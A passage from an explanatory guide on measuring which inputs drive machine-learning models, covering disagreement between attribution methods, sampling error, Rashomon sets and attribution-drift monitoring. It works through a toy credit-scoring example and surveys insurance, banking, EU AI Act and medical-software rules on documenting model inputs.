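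The researchers turned these concerns into six measures. The simplest, feature agreement, is the share of the top k inputs that two explanations have in common. Rank agreement counts an input only if it also has the same position in both. If one method ranks income, debt and age highest, in that order, and another ranks debt, income and job, their feature agreement is 2/3 and their rank agreement is 0. Other measures check whether the two explanations give an input's effect the same sign, or compare how they order a set of inputs chosen by the user.

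Krishna and colleagues applied six attribution methods to models trained on four datasets. For a model that classified news articles, they compared the 11 words that each method ranked highest, and most pairs of methods had a rank agreement below 0.1. In a criminal justice dataset with seven inputs, any two lists of five must share at least three, so some of the methods' apparently better agreement on the top five was guaranteed. Reports of agreement should therefore include the agreement expected by chance, which is 5/7 here.

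Some of this disagreement is expected, because the methods measure different things. Plain gradients agreed strongly with gradients averaged over noisy copies of the input, and both measure how steeply the output changes. Gradient × input agreed with integrated gradients, and both credit each input with part of the output. The two pairs disagreed with each other. For images, agreement also depended on the size of the pieces being scored. LIME and KernelSHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when they scored whole regions, but two gradient methods had a correlation of 0.001 when they scored single pixels.

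The researchers then showed pairs of conflicting explanations to 25 people, 13 from universities and 12 from industry, and asked which they would rely on. When people saw a disagreement, they chose KernelSHAP in 67% of the cases where it was an option and gradient × input in 7%. They often cited a method's theory or publication date, or said that one explanation matched their intuition. Of the 14 who had met such disagreements in their own work, seven used personal rules of thumb, five had no clear way to resolve them, and only two suggested measuring faithfulness.

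These samples are small, but choosing the more intuitive explanation is poor practice for an assessor, because the test is meant to find out whether the model does something unexpected. It would be better to check first whether the methods use the same baseline and explain the same output. If they do, the assessor can change the inputs on which the methods disagree and see how the prediction responds.

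*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more. Greater agreement could make explanations less confusing, but it is not evidence that they are faithful to the model, since two methods can share the same mistake.

### Sampling error

Even with a single model and method, a ranking can change with the cases used to calculate it. In the credit model, the permutation importance averaged over the whole population is 0.036 for debt and 0.025 for low income. If an assessor has only 100 applicants with known outcomes, the estimated difference has a standard error of about 0.013, which is larger than the true difference of 0.011. Low income would rank above debt in nearly one sample in five. With 1,000 applicants, this would happen in fewer than one sample in 200.

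An assessor can estimate this uncertainty with a bootstrap. The software draws a new sample of the same size from the test cases, allowing repeats, and recalculates the importance scores. After 500 or more repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form an interval. To compare two inputs, the assessor should calculate an interval for the difference between their scores, because two separate intervals can overlap even when one input's score is reliably higher.

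A list of the top five inputs needs a further check, because the fifth and sixth may be almost tied. A simple check is to record how often each input makes the top five across the bootstrap samples. For a formal test, the assessor can choose the top five using one set of cases, then use a second set to test whether each of them scores higher than every input left out. With 66 inputs, that means 5 × 61 = 305 comparisons. If the list passes only when every comparison is significant at the 5% level, the chance of wrongly approving it is at most 5%, so no correction for the number of comparisons is needed. Near-ties will often make a list fail, and it is then more honest to report the tie than to stop at five.

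Bootstrapping the test cases doesn't show what would happen if the firm trained the model again. To estimate that, the assessor also has to resample the training data and retrain.

### Small changes to a case

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues list instability among the limitations of explanation techniques, because small changes to the data can lead to drastically different explanations. This is most worrying when the prediction barely changes, as with the earlier model that outputs the smaller of its two inputs. If the inputs are 1.00 and 1.01, integrated gradients with a baseline of zero gives all the credit to the first input. Swapping the two values moves all the credit to the second input, although the output is still 1.00. Shapley values give each input half the credit in both cases.

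An assessor can test whether a ranking is stable by changing each input by an amount that doesn't matter in practice, such as the rounding error in a reported income, and recording how often this changes which inputs rank highest. If the attribution method uses random samples, the assessor also needs to run it repeatedly on the unchanged case to distinguish variation caused by sampling from variation caused by the input changes.

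However, a stable attribution is not always useful. For the curve 4x(1 − x), increasing x raises the output just below 0.5 and lowers it just above. The attribution is about 1.00 on both sides, so it is stable but doesn't show whether to increase or decrease x. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a proof that any method whose attributions change smoothly can fail in this way near the point where the right direction switches.

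### Equally accurate models that rely on different inputs

Leo Breiman used the term "Rashomon effect", after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event, for the fact that many different models can fit the same data about equally well. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, propose reporting the full range of importance across such models. They first define a model's reliance on an input:

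model reliance = error with the input shuffled / original error

A model's reliance on a feature is its error after the feature's values are shuffled, divided by its original error. A value of 1 means no reliance, and 2 means that shuffling doubles the error. Model class reliance is the range from the lowest to the highest reliance among all models of a given type whose error is within a chosen tolerance of a reference model's error.

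The lender's formula, f, has a reliance of 1.17 on low income, 1.25 on high debt and 1 on a recent move. The second lender's formula, g, uses the recent move instead of income, and has a reliance of 1 on income. The range for income is therefore at least 1 to 1.17. Debt has no substitute in the data, so every model that predicts as well as these two has a reliance of exactly 1.25 on it.

Fisher and colleagues used this approach on COMPAS, a proprietary model for predicting reoffending that they could not examine directly. They trained models to predict its violent reoffending scores for 3,373 defendants from Broward County, Florida, and allowed errors up to about 10% above the reference model's.

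| Inputs | Reliance of the reference model | Range across good models | 95% bootstrap interval for the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race and sex | 1.09 | 1.00 to 1.56 | 1.00 to 1.73 |
| Age, prior offences and whether the charge was a felony | 2.78 | 1.77 to 3.61 | 1.62 to 3.96 |

They conclude that race and sex played between no role and a modest one in the score, and mattered less than the other three inputs. This assumes that at least one of their good models relied on each group of inputs as much as COMPAS relied on that group or on unrecorded proxies for it. They can't verify that without access to COMPAS. The ranges also depend on the tolerance, and computing them for neural networks was an unsolved problem at the time.

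Assessors who can test the deployed model don't need a range to find out which inputs it uses. The range is more useful when they can't test the model, when a firm presents the ranking as a fact about the world, or when the firm plans to retrain, since the next version may depend on different inputs.

*Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness* (2025) describes newer ways to summarize sets of good models, including the full distribution of importance scores and lists of inputs that consistently outrank others. *From Sequential Nodes to GPU Batches* (2026) counts how often each input appears in good models that use only a few inputs. An input that appears in nearly all of them is hard to replace, while one that appears in about half may have a correlated substitute. If the two lenders' formulas were the only good models, debt would appear in both, while income and the recent move would each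 appear in one.

An input ranking can change considerably when it is based on several good models instead of one. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) compares rankings based on different numbers of near-optimal trees, using 20 bootstrap samples per dataset. On a banking dataset, the ranking from the single best tree had a correlation of −0.22 with the ranking from 10,000 trees. The ranking from 100 trees had a correlation of 0.64 with the 10,000-tree ranking and shared its top five inputs.

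Most of this work considers only one type of model at a time. *CASHomon Sets* (Ewald, Binder and colleagues, 2026) searched across several types and found that feature importance could vary substantially between them. The paper questions the common practice of drawing conclusions about data from a single type of model.

*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) compared the SHAP rankings of input features for individual predictions between models that gave the same classification. In 35.4% of 93,510 comparisons across 24 datasets, the two models' rankings had a correlation below 0.5. Rankings from models of the same type usually agreed, but those from tree-based models often differed from those from linear models. The paper also argues that more data would not remove this difference if inputs interact, because a linear model can't represent the interaction.

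The paper calls this an "explanation lottery", but the differing explanations can all be correct. Two models can classify a case identically but assign it different probabilities, or respond differently if an input changes, and SHAP should then give different results. The finding is a reason not to use one model's attributions to explain another's decisions, even if the two have always agreed so far.

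### Testing independently of the model's owner

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues warn that a model's owner can produce plausible but misleading explanations. Assessors should therefore choose their own cases and baseline, and use them to calculate attributions themselves or at least to check a sample of the owner's. They also need evidence that the model they are testing is the one in use, such as a match between its predictions and records from the live system. If the owner allows no queries, assessors should say that the explanations are unverified.

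### What to record beside each ranking

In their 2026 survey, Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item reporting checklist for studies that rely on attributions. They argue that an attribution has meaning only under the assumptions used to compute it, and they identify five choices that can determine the result:

- what it means for an input to be absent
- the baseline
- the path from the baseline to the case, for methods such as integrated gradients
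- how the software alters the case, for methods such as LIME
- the rule for passing credit back through a network, for methods such as layer-wise relevance propagation

Few methods involve all five, so a record can mark the others as not applicable. It should also include the results of the checks on faithfulness and stability. For the credit applicant with low income and high debt, it might look like this:

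| What to record | Entry for the credit applicant |
|---|---|
| Model and output | Lender's formula f, probability of default, 0.50 |
| Question | Why is this applicant's risk higher than average? |
| Method | Exact Shapley values, with no random sampling |
| Absent inputs | Replaced with values from randomly chosen applicants |
| Baseline | All applicants, average risk 0.225 |
| Result | Debt 0.15, income 0.125, recent move 0 |
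| Direct check | Risk falls to 0.15 without high debt and to 0.20 without low income; changing the recent move has no effect |
| Correlated inputs | Recent move always equals low income in the data |
| Equally accurate alternative | Formula g, which gives the 0.125 to the recent move |
| Not established | Whether low income causes default |

For a ranking across many cases, the record also needs the number of cases, where they came from, the measure of error, and an interval for each score or difference. It should list every method the assessor tried, including those with less convenient results.

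## Keeping the list of critical inputs current after deployment

A ranking describes one version of a model, tested on one set of cases. After deployment, different people apply for loans, suppliers redefine their data and developers retrain the model, so a list of critical inputs can become wrong even though nobody has edited it. Assessors can only notice this if each entry records what they measured, how and when. The entry for high debt in the credit model might look like this:

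| Field | Entry for high debt (D) |
|---|---|
| Definition | 1 if the applicant's unsecured debts exceed €20,000, otherwise 0 |
| Source | Credit bureau's monthly file, format version 4 |
| Reason for listing | Largest average influence; a hidden debt could lead to a loan the applicant can't repay |
| Measured influence | 0.125 on 1 June 2026 (average size of its Shapley value, with the training applicants as the baseline) |
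| Expected direction | High debt raises every applicant's predicted risk |
| Acceptable range | Influence between 0.115 and 0.135 each month; no more than 1% of values missing |
| Owner | Head of credit data |
| Model version | Formula f, version 1.0 |

US insurers may already have much of this on file. In its appendix, the NAIC asks them for a data dictionary with every variable's name, type, definition and rationale, at least one plot of how each variable relates to the outcome, and a description of how they calculated importance.

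An acceptable range can apply to an input's values or to its influence. Limits on values catch faulty data. In radiology, for example, *RAISE* (Cardoso, Moosbauer and colleagues, 2023) recommends checking that scanner settings, image resolution and the use of contrast stay within specified bounds. Limits on influence catch changes in what drives the predictions, and the assessor has to base them on how much the influence ordinarily varies. With 1,000 applicants a month, sampling error would typically move the figure for debt by less than 0.001, so the range in the table mostly allows for small changes in who applies.

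The owner should be someone who will hear about a change to the data before it happens.

### Changes in inputs, outcomes and attributions

Input drift is a change in the distribution of the inputs, such as more applicants with high debt. Concept drift is a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes, such as a higher default rate among people with the same income and debt. Attribution drift is a change in how strongly a deployed model's predictions depend on each input. Each can occur without at least one of the others, as four versions of the lender's situation show. The influence figures are average absolute Shapley values, with the original applicants as the baseline throughout.

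| What changes | Influence of L | Influence of D | Influence of M | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.10 | 0.125 | 0 | 0.146 |
| Most applicants now have high debt but not low income | 0.115 | 0.105 | 0 | 0.146 |
| People with high debt only now default at a rate of 0.40, up from 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.125 | 0 | 0.176 |
| The lender replaces formula f with formula g | 0 | 0.125 | 0.10 | 0.146 |

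In the new mix, we assume that 80% of applicants have only high debt, 10% have only low income and 10% have neither. The formula still gives the true default rate for each group, and its error is almost unchanged. But income has overtaken debt as the most influential input, and a lender that monitored only accuracy would not notice. Compared with the original population, an applicant with only high debt has 0.10 added to their predicted risk for the debt and 0.125 subtracted for not having a low income.

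The result depends on keeping the old baseline. If the lender recalculated the Shapley values with the new applicants as the baseline, income would have an influence of 0.034 and debt 0.064, so debt would still rank first. A monitoring system that updates its baseline every month can therefore hide a change, or report one caused only by the update.

When default rates rise only for people with high debt, the attributions stay the same, because neither the formula nor the applicants have changed. The lender will find out only when the loans go bad. *Explanation Shift* (Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges that monitoring attributions cannot detect pure concept drift or predict a loss of accuracy.

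### Comparing the live ranking with the training ranking

SageMaker Clarify, a monitoring tool from Amazon's cloud business AWS, reduces attribution drift to a single score called normalized discounted cumulative gain (NDCG). AWS's *Feature attribution drift for models in production* describes the calculation, which amounts to the following steps:

1. Calculate each input's overall attribution on the training data, and sort the inputs from highest to lowest.
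2. At regular intervals, do the same for recent live cases.
3. Take the inputs in their live order, but use their training attributions. Divide each attribution by log₂(i + 1), where i is the input's position in the live order, and add up the results. This sum is the discounted cumulative gain (DCG).
4. Divide by the DCG of the original order. The result is 1 if the order has not changed.
5. Raise an alert if the result is below 0.90.

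The divisors for the first three positions are 1, 1.585 and 2, so the score falls most when an input that mattered a lot in training drops from the top. Suppose inputs A, B and C had training attributions of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The DCG of the original order is 0.5 + 0.3/1.585 + 0.2/2 = 0.789. If A and B swap places, the DCG is 0.3 + 0.5/1.585 + 0.2/2 = 0.715, and the score is 0.715/0.789 = 0.906.

| Live order | NDCG | Alert at 0.90? |
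|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 1 | No |
| B, A, C | 0.906 | No |
| C, A, B | 0.843 | Yes |
| C, B, A | 0.810 | Yes |

The model can therefore acquire a new leading input without triggering an alert. In the credit model, the new mix of applicants puts income ahead of debt and scores 0.951. Replacing f with g scores 0.930, even though the influence of income falls to zero and a previously ignored input comes second. The acceptable range for debt would catch the new mix, because 0.105 is below the minimum of 0.115. Similar ranges for income and recent moves would catch the switch to g.

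NDCG also uses only the order of the live attributions, not their size. If they became 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04 for A, B and C, the predictions would depend almost entirely on A, but the score would still be 1. However, the score drops only slightly when features with nearly equal training attributions swap places, which can happen through sampling error alone. With training attributions of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, swapping the top two gives a score of 0.99.

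An alert doesn't identify the input responsible. According to AWS's *Model Feature Attribution Drift Violations*, the tool evaluates all the inputs together, so its log has no field for individual ones. It makes sense to add a separate alert for each critical input that leaves its range, and another for when the leading input changes.

### What attribution monitoring adds to input monitoring

Some critics object that monitoring attribution drift often adds little to ordinary input monitoring. They must be right in one respect, because attributions depend only on the inputs while the model and baseline stay the same. Any drift in the attributions therefore comes from a change in the inputs, which a perfect input monitor would catch.

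Many real input monitors, however, test each input separately, so they miss changes in how inputs combine. They also raise alerts about inputs that the model doesn't use. If more well-paid people started moving house, for example, an input monitor would flag M, although f doesn't use it.

Mougan and colleagues tried to exploit this by training a second model, a detector, to distinguish the attributions of new cases from those of older ones. The better it does so, the more the attributions have drifted. In one experiment, they gradually made two inputs more correlated without changing the distribution of either, and checked how closely several drift scores followed the change. The attribution detector's score had a correlation of 0.99 with the strength of the inputs' correlation, compared with 0.52 for NDCG, 0.18 for a detector trained on the raw inputs, and 0.01 for a standard test of each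 input. If the raw-input detector was a logistic regression, like the attribution detector, its poor result is not surprising, because a logistic regression can't detect a change in correlation unless it is also given the product of the inputs. A more flexible detector might have done much better.

A second experiment supports the critics. Mougan and colleagues gradually added people from an ethnic group missing from the training data. The standard test of each input tracked the group's size as closely as the attribution detector did, with correlations of 0.99 and 0.98. NDCG's correlation was 0.81 for a boosted-tree model and 0.37 for a logistic regression.

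Attribution rankings can also stay the same while a model gets much worse. In *FMMO*, Zafar, El-Sharif and Khan (2026) added random noise to the inputs of trained models. On one synthetic dataset, a random forest's AUROC fell from 0.947 to 0.846, but the five inputs with the highest average SHAP values remained the same and in the same order. Noise makes an input less informative without necessarily changing how much the model relies on it. For a boosted-tree model on the same data, one of the top five inputs changed.

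On data from a consumer spending survey, an input monitor flagged every noisy batch, while the top five SHAP inputs stayed the same. Zafar and colleagues present this as a weakness of SHAP, but the random forest's AUROC also stayed at 0.87, so there was arguably no problem to detect. In their more worrying results on criminal justice records, strong noise in age and race raised the false positive rate from 38% to 70% for the protected group and from 10% to 36% for the other group. Accuracy fell by only about four percentage points in each group, and the SHAP explanations remained largely stable. A lender worried about discrimination should therefore monitor error rates by group as soon as outcomes are available.

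Zafar and colleagues recommend combining several monitors and raising an alert if any one of them signals a change. Their system raised an alert in all 22 tests with changed data, including several in which performance barely moved. They did not test it on unchanged data, so its false-alarm rate is unknown.

False alarms can make monitoring useless. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, ran five input monitors for 30 simulated days on random batches from an unchanged dataset. The population stability index, which is popular in credit scoring, compares the share of cases in each of several ranges with the original share. It raised an alarm on all 30 days with 50 cases a day, on 29 days with 100, on about 12 with 150, and on fewer than two with 200. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares whole distributions, averaged fewer than 0.5 days with false alarms out of 30 at every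 batch size. Another method had similarly few false alarms but missed nearly all the real changes Singh introduced.

These figures don't apply directly to attribution monitors, but an assessor can measure false alarms the same way, by repeatedly drawing batches from old data and counting the alerts.

Attributions may be more useful for finding the cause of a problem than for detecting it. *DriftGuard* (2026), a paper on supply-chain forecasts, describes using changes in SHAP values to diagnose drift and choose a remedy. If a lender's input monitor flags 20 columns at once, attributions can show which of them matter to the predictions.

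### Comparing two versions of a model

The objection doesn't apply when the model itself changes, because an input monitor can't distinguish f from g. Attributions can, if the assessor calculates them for both versions on the same cases and with the same baseline:

change for input i = attribution in the new version − attribution in the old version

For the applicant with low income and high debt, replacing f with g changes the contribution of income by −0.125, debt by 0 and the recent move by +0.125. The changes add up to zero because the prediction is still 0.50.

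*Delta-Audit* (Hemmat and Fatemi, 2025) compared 45 pairs of models on three small datasets, using a simpler attribution method that sets one input at a time to its average. Some changes, such as a different search routine for the same algorithm, left the top ten inputs identical. Allowing deeper trees in a boosted model shifted the attributions most. Accuracy alone would not have shown which updates changed what the model relied on.

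NAIC asks insurers for a simpler comparison. Under item B.5.d of its appendix, an insurer that replaces a model lists the variables it dropped, the reasons for dropping them, and the variables it added, so that regulators can spend more time on variables they have not yet reviewed. This would show that g uses recent moves instead of income, but not that a new version relied twice as heavily on debt, or that the definition of high debt had changed while its name stayed the same. An assessor should therefore compare definitions and measured influence as well as names.

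Explanations also need updating along with the model. In *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?*, Ozechi (2026) trained fraud detectors on successive periods of card transactions and tested each explanation by replacing its top five inputs with typical values. Replacing the inputs picked by the original detector's explanations changed an updated detector's score only 72% to 77% as much as replacing those picked by the updated detector's own explanations. The change was still about 14 to 16 times as large as when inputs were chosen at random, and the gap between the old and new explanations didn't widen over time. Ozechi concludes that firms that need accurate explanations should regenerate them after every update.

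Rankings of input importance change at very different speeds. In *Intelligent Embedding Pruning for Large-Scale Recommendation Models* (2026), between 9% and 12% of the top 100 inputs to three recommendation models changed after one month, and between 20% and 34% after two. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) reports that, with strongly correlated inputs, repeated retraining on increasingly noisy synthetic data reduced the correlation with the original ranking to 0.18 by the 31st round. *From drift to adaptation to the failed ml model* (2026) describes an industrial model whose ranking stayed nearly the same through several updates, despite input drift and concept drift. Firms can't rely on a standard interval for updating the list, so they should set one based on the changes they see in their own models.

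### What should trigger a review

Some events call for a review whatever the monitors show. The most obvious is retraining, including automatic retraining that no one has to approve. The assessor should then repeat the measurements for every input on the list and again screen the inputs that are not on it.

Revisions can also create legal duties. *Filing of scoring models (or other scoring processes)*, in the New York Codes, Rules and Regulations as they stood in March 2024, requires an insurer that revises a credit-based scoring model for personal insurance to file a summary with the state's insurance regulator within 45 days after it starts using the revision. The regulator can ask for more information if the summary is inadequate. A new model must be filed 45 days before use, but a revised model can affect customers for weeks before the regulator learns of it, which makes the insurer's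 own review more important.

A new data supplier can change what an input measures even if the input's name stays the same. The old supplier might report income before tax and the new one after tax, so some applicants would move into the low-income group without earning any less. The lender can check for this before it switches by comparing data from both suppliers for the same applicants. The same applies to a new version of a score bought from a vendor.

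A changed definition has a similar effect even if the supplier stays the same. Suppose the credit bureau lowers its threshold for high debt from €20,000 to €15,000. Formula f would immediately add at least 0.15 to the predicted risk of everyone whose debt falls between the two thresholds, although their debts hadn't changed. An input monitor would probably detect the extra cases, but it couldn't distinguish a new definition from a real rise in borrowing. The entry therefore needs an exact definition and an owner who hears from the supplier.

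A new use can make an unimportant input critical even if the model and data stay the same. When the card company uses its model to flag likely defaulters, signing up at night never changes who gets flagged. If the company used the same predictions to set interest rates, customers who signed up at night could pay higher rates.

After an incident, such as a loan approved because the software read a missing debt figure as zero, the assessor should rerun the case with the correct value to confirm which input caused the error. The assessor should also search other applicants' files for the same fault, since it may have gone unnoticed. If that input wasn't on the list, the assessor should add it and find out why the original screening left it out.

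NAIC also recommends asking insurers how they measure a model's obsolescence and when they plan to update or replace it. It notes that unstable results are not necessarily a bad sign; for example, new car technology can reduce the number of claims. An entry that leaves its acceptable range may therefore need a new range rather than a correction to the model, but the owner should record the reason before changing the range.

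## What regulators ask to see

Regulators differ in what they ask about a model's inputs. In US insurance, a state can demand a ranking of every input before an insurer uses a model. US banking agencies mostly let each bank decide what evidence to produce. Medical regulators care more about whether a doctor knows what information a model needs.

### New York's filing rule

Insurers in New York that use credit information to price personal insurance, such as car or home policies, must file their scoring models with the state's insurance regulator at least 45 days before use. Under the New York Codes, Rules and Regulations, the filing must list all the factors in the model and their relative importance. It must also contain the algorithm, the sources and dates of the data behind it, and at least three detailed examples of a score calculation.

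The rule doesn't define "relative importance", so the insurer can choose the method. If the lender in the credit example had to file its formula, f, it could accurately report low income's share of the total importance as 41% using permutation importance, 44% using average Shapley values computed by replacement, or 0% using conditional permutation.

Because the filing includes the algorithm, the regulator can run invented cases through it and see how each input affects the output. Recalculating the ranking is harder because it takes data on real applicants, and the rule requires only a description of that data.

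### Four levels of request

NAIC, the state commissioners' association, goes into much more detail in its appendix on tree-based models. The appendix is guidance, and a state can ask for more or less. It has 80 items, each with a level that tells the regulator when to ask for it:

- Level 1 (37 items) is necessary to begin a review.
- Level 2 (24 items) is necessary to continue with all but the most basic models.
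- Level 3 (13 items) is for concerns that the first two levels did not resolve.
- Level 4 (six items) is for concerns that remain after that, typically serious ones about excessive, inadequate or unfairly discriminatory rates.

These are the main exhibits on inputs:

| Exhibit | Level | What the regulator can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Data dictionary | 1 | What each input means and why the insurer uses it |
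| Importance plot, with the method stated | 1 | Which inputs the model depends on most |
| Plot and rationale for each input | 1 | Whether the direction and shape of its effect make sense |
| Documentation for reproducing any rate | 1 | Exactly how the model calculates |
| Five to ten sample records with predictions | 2 | Whether the documentation matches the model |
| Correlation matrix | 3 | Which inputs share information |
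| Sensitivity tests | 3 | Whether a small change in one input moves the premium a lot |
| Rejected inputs, with reasons | 4 | What the insurer tried and left out |
| Top five inputs behind premium swings | 4 | Which inputs will change customers' bills most |

The levels keep simple reviews short, but they put the importance plot at Level 1 and the correlation matrix at Level 3, and a reviewer needs to read the two together. In the earlier example, half the trees used low income and half used the recent move. Shuffling income would therefore move each prediction half as far, and because the measure squares the error, income's permutation importance would fall to a quarter of its value without the duplication. A reviewer who stopped at Level 1 could see the low score without learning that a duplicate column had caused it.

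### How a reviewer reads the exhibits

A reviewer can start by marking unfamiliar inputs in the data dictionary, then find each one in the importance plot. A separate plot of each input's effect should show the direction the insurer expects. NAIC accepts partial dependence, accumulated local effects or Shapley plots for this, but cautions that partial dependence assumes an input is independent of the others. In the model that splits its trees between income and recent moves, partial dependence rises by only 0.10 for each input. But the average risk of real applicants with low income is 0.20 higher than everyone else's, because they have all moved recently too.

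The sample records let the reviewer check the arithmetic. For an applicant with low income and high debt, the reviewer should be able to use the lender's documentation to reproduce 0.05 + 0.10 + 0.15 + 0.20 = 0.50. This check is weak if the firm picks the records. Even ten records drawn at random have only about a 10% chance of including one affected by an error that occurs in 1% of records.

It is better for the regulator to choose the cases. The NAIC suggests asking for a spreadsheet or similar calculator (a Level 3 item) so that regulators can change one input at a time. It acknowledges that the calculator may be proprietary and that regulators may be unable to get the inputs for some models, such as those that use credit records or track driving.

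An insurer can meet the Level 1 request for complete documentation with tree diagrams, a set of if-else statements, or a table of every combination of inputs and its prediction. For the credit model's three recorded inputs, that table has eight rows. With dozens of inputs, it would be too long to be practical, so the insurer would have to supply the trees. The regulator could then reproduce any prediction but would still need the plots, because nobody could understand hundreds of trees by reading them.

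The list of rejected inputs lets a regulator ask why an insurer dropped an input it had found predictive, since the reasons may be unrelated to expected losses. The list also helps to reveal data dredging, which means testing so many inputs that some look useful by chance. If an insurer tests 200 useless inputs at the 5% significance level, about ten will pass, and without the list the regulator would not know about the other 190.

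The exhibit on premium swings uses each customer's previous premium as the baseline, so the inputs behind the swings can differ from the model's most important inputs. A driver's age might rank first in both the old and new models without changing any bill. But if a home insurer adds the age of the roof, which ranks twelfth, and charges 25% more for old roofs, a customer with an old roof who paid $1,200 will now pay $1,500.

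Another item, at Level 3, concerns inputs that an insurer records when a customer joins and never updates, such as a past lapse in coverage. The model may handle such an input correctly at first, but the customer's rate can later stop reflecting their current risk.

### The commissioners' shared review service

State regulators can ask NAIC staff to review a model. A June 2025 draft manual describes the procedure (NAIC, 2025), and NAIC minutes show that its actuarial task force adopted a manual that November. A state signs a confidentiality agreement and pays nothing for reviews. Some states sign in case their own modeling expert resigns.

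Under the draft, the state regulator first checks a shared database for an existing review of the model. If there is none, the regulator collects the insurer's documents and requests a report from NAIC staff, who reply within two business days with a completion date. The staff also reserve two later slots to examine the insurer's answers to any objections. Because staff time is limited, the draft restricts the service, with some exceptions, to the 20 largest insurance groups and to vendors licensed or operating in at least ten states. Each state can submit two models a month for initial review.

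The staff do not recommend accepting or rejecting a model or any of its inputs. NAIC (2025) reminded the industry of this in a meeting summary and described the team's reports as working papers for state regulators. The staff also do not separately analyze whether inputs correlate with unlawful characteristics, or whether the model has a disparate impact, meaning a disproportionate effect on a protected group. A report without criticisms is therefore not evidence that a model is free of proxies. The state has to run these analyses itself or require them from the insurer.

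States also lack common standards for what to accept. According to NAIC minutes, one participant objected that regulators must address such questions one filing and one variable at a time, with no agreement on what is acceptable. Regulators are still learning the methods, too. The task force's training sessions in early 2026 covered Shapley values and large language models (NAIC, 2026).

A newer tool covers more kinds of AI but collects less information about influence. The draft in NAIC's *AI Systems Evaluation Tool Pilot* (2026) has 13 questions about each high-risk system, covering topics such as its limitations, its testing and any regulatory action over its use, but none calls for a ranking of inputs. In a separate exhibit, insurers report whether and how they use each of 24 types of data, including income, job history, aerial imagery and voice analysis, and where they get it. Insurers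 decide which systems are high-risk, but regulators can ask how they decided.

Twelve states were testing the tool by August 2026, and the NAIC committee in charge hoped to adopt it at its fall meeting. A regulator could learn from a list of data types that the lender uses income and debt, but would have to ask separately how much each one matters.

Another proposal, a framework for third-party data and models used in pricing and underwriting, was open for comment until 5 August, according to NAIC's *2026 Summer National Meeting* (2026). The law firm Alston & Bird describes a planned registry of vendors that would not be a licensing system and would leave insurers responsible for checking what they buy.

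### Banks in the United States, Canada and Britain

In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other US banking agencies replaced SR 11-7, their model risk guidance since 2011, with SR 26-2. The agencies mention interpretability measures as one way to assess whether a model's design is sound. They say that for some models, these measures or a comparison with other models may be more practical than evaluating the theory behind the design. They don't name a method or ask for a ranking, and the guidance contains nothing like the insurance exhibits.

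The guidance sets no enforceable standards, and the agencies will not criticize a bank just for departing from it. They can still act if poor model risk management leads to a violation of law or unsafe practices. They expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Because it excludes generative and agentic AI, a bank that uses a language model to summarize loan applications must work out its own controls, including which parts of the prompt to test.

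The agencies want the most rigorous oversight for material models, which they identify by purpose and by the size of the business affected. They define model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences. This focus is sensible for a bank supervisor, but it could leave out some critical inputs. An input that leads a model to treat a few hundred applicants unfairly may barely affect a large bank's finances.

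Canada's Guideline E-23 covers insurers as well as banks. Its definition of a model includes AI and machine learning and, unlike the US guidance, does not exclude generative systems. Institutions must keep an inventory of their models, rate each one's risk and match the depth of review to the rating. As in the US guidance, institutions choose their own explanation method.

Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority, which oversees the soundness of banks, has had model risk principles in force since May 2024. Under these principles, a model's interpretability and explainability are factors in judging its complexity, which affects how closely the bank should control it. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) oversees how firms treat customers and has written no new rules for AI. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that existing rules apply instead, including the Consumer Duty, which requires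 firms to aim for good outcomes for retail customers, and a regime that holds named senior managers accountable.

The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026), published on 19 October, gives examples of good and poor practice drawn from contact with industry, supervisory work and programmes in which firms test AI. A summary by the law firm Latham & Watkins in LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026) identifies three areas of focus: the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience. It advises firms to compare each use of AI with the examples and prepare evidence that they meet the regulator's expectations.

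Explainability was a recurring theme of the FCA's Mills Review in July, according to the law firm Freshfields (2026). According to the review, even capable models need controls for explainability and reliability. Freshfields expects that firms will have to consider the quality of data inputs, testing before deployment and monitoring afterwards. The FCA confirmed in a speech accompanying the October examples that it was building the review's recommendations into its current work, LawFuel reports.

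### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, requires providers of high-risk systems to document them. High-risk systems include those that assess people's creditworthiness and those that price life or health insurance, but not those that price car or home insurance, the subject of NAIC's appendix.

Under Article 11, a provider must write technical documentation before it sells the system or puts it into service, and must keep it up to date. Annex IV of the Act specifies what the documentation must contain, including the system's general logic, the main design choices and assumptions, the origin and characteristics of the training data, and "the relevance of the different parameters". An importance ranking would be a natural way to meet the last requirement. But "parameters" could mean either the inputs or the numbers a model learns in training, and the annex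 doesn't specify how to measure relevance.

Under Article 13, the provider's instructions to the organization using the system must, where appropriate, specify the input data and describe any capability the system has to help explain its output. Under Article 26, an organization that controls the input data must ensure the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. A lender that bought formula f would therefore need to know what counts as high debt, and would be responsible for supplying debt figures that fit that definition.

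Under the 2024 text of the Act, most of these duties apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them until 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. Firms should check the amended text before relying on either set of dates.

Providers of new general-purpose models, such as large language models, have had separate duties since August 2025. These include documenting the kinds of input and output a model handles, such as text or images. This documentation helps companies that build products on the model, but it doesn't show which parts of a prompt influence a reply.

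### Medical software

US law exempts some clinical advice software from medical device regulation. Among other conditions, clinicians must be able to review the basis for a recommendation independently instead of relying mainly on the software. The exemption excludes software that analyses medical images, such as a network that reads chest X-rays.

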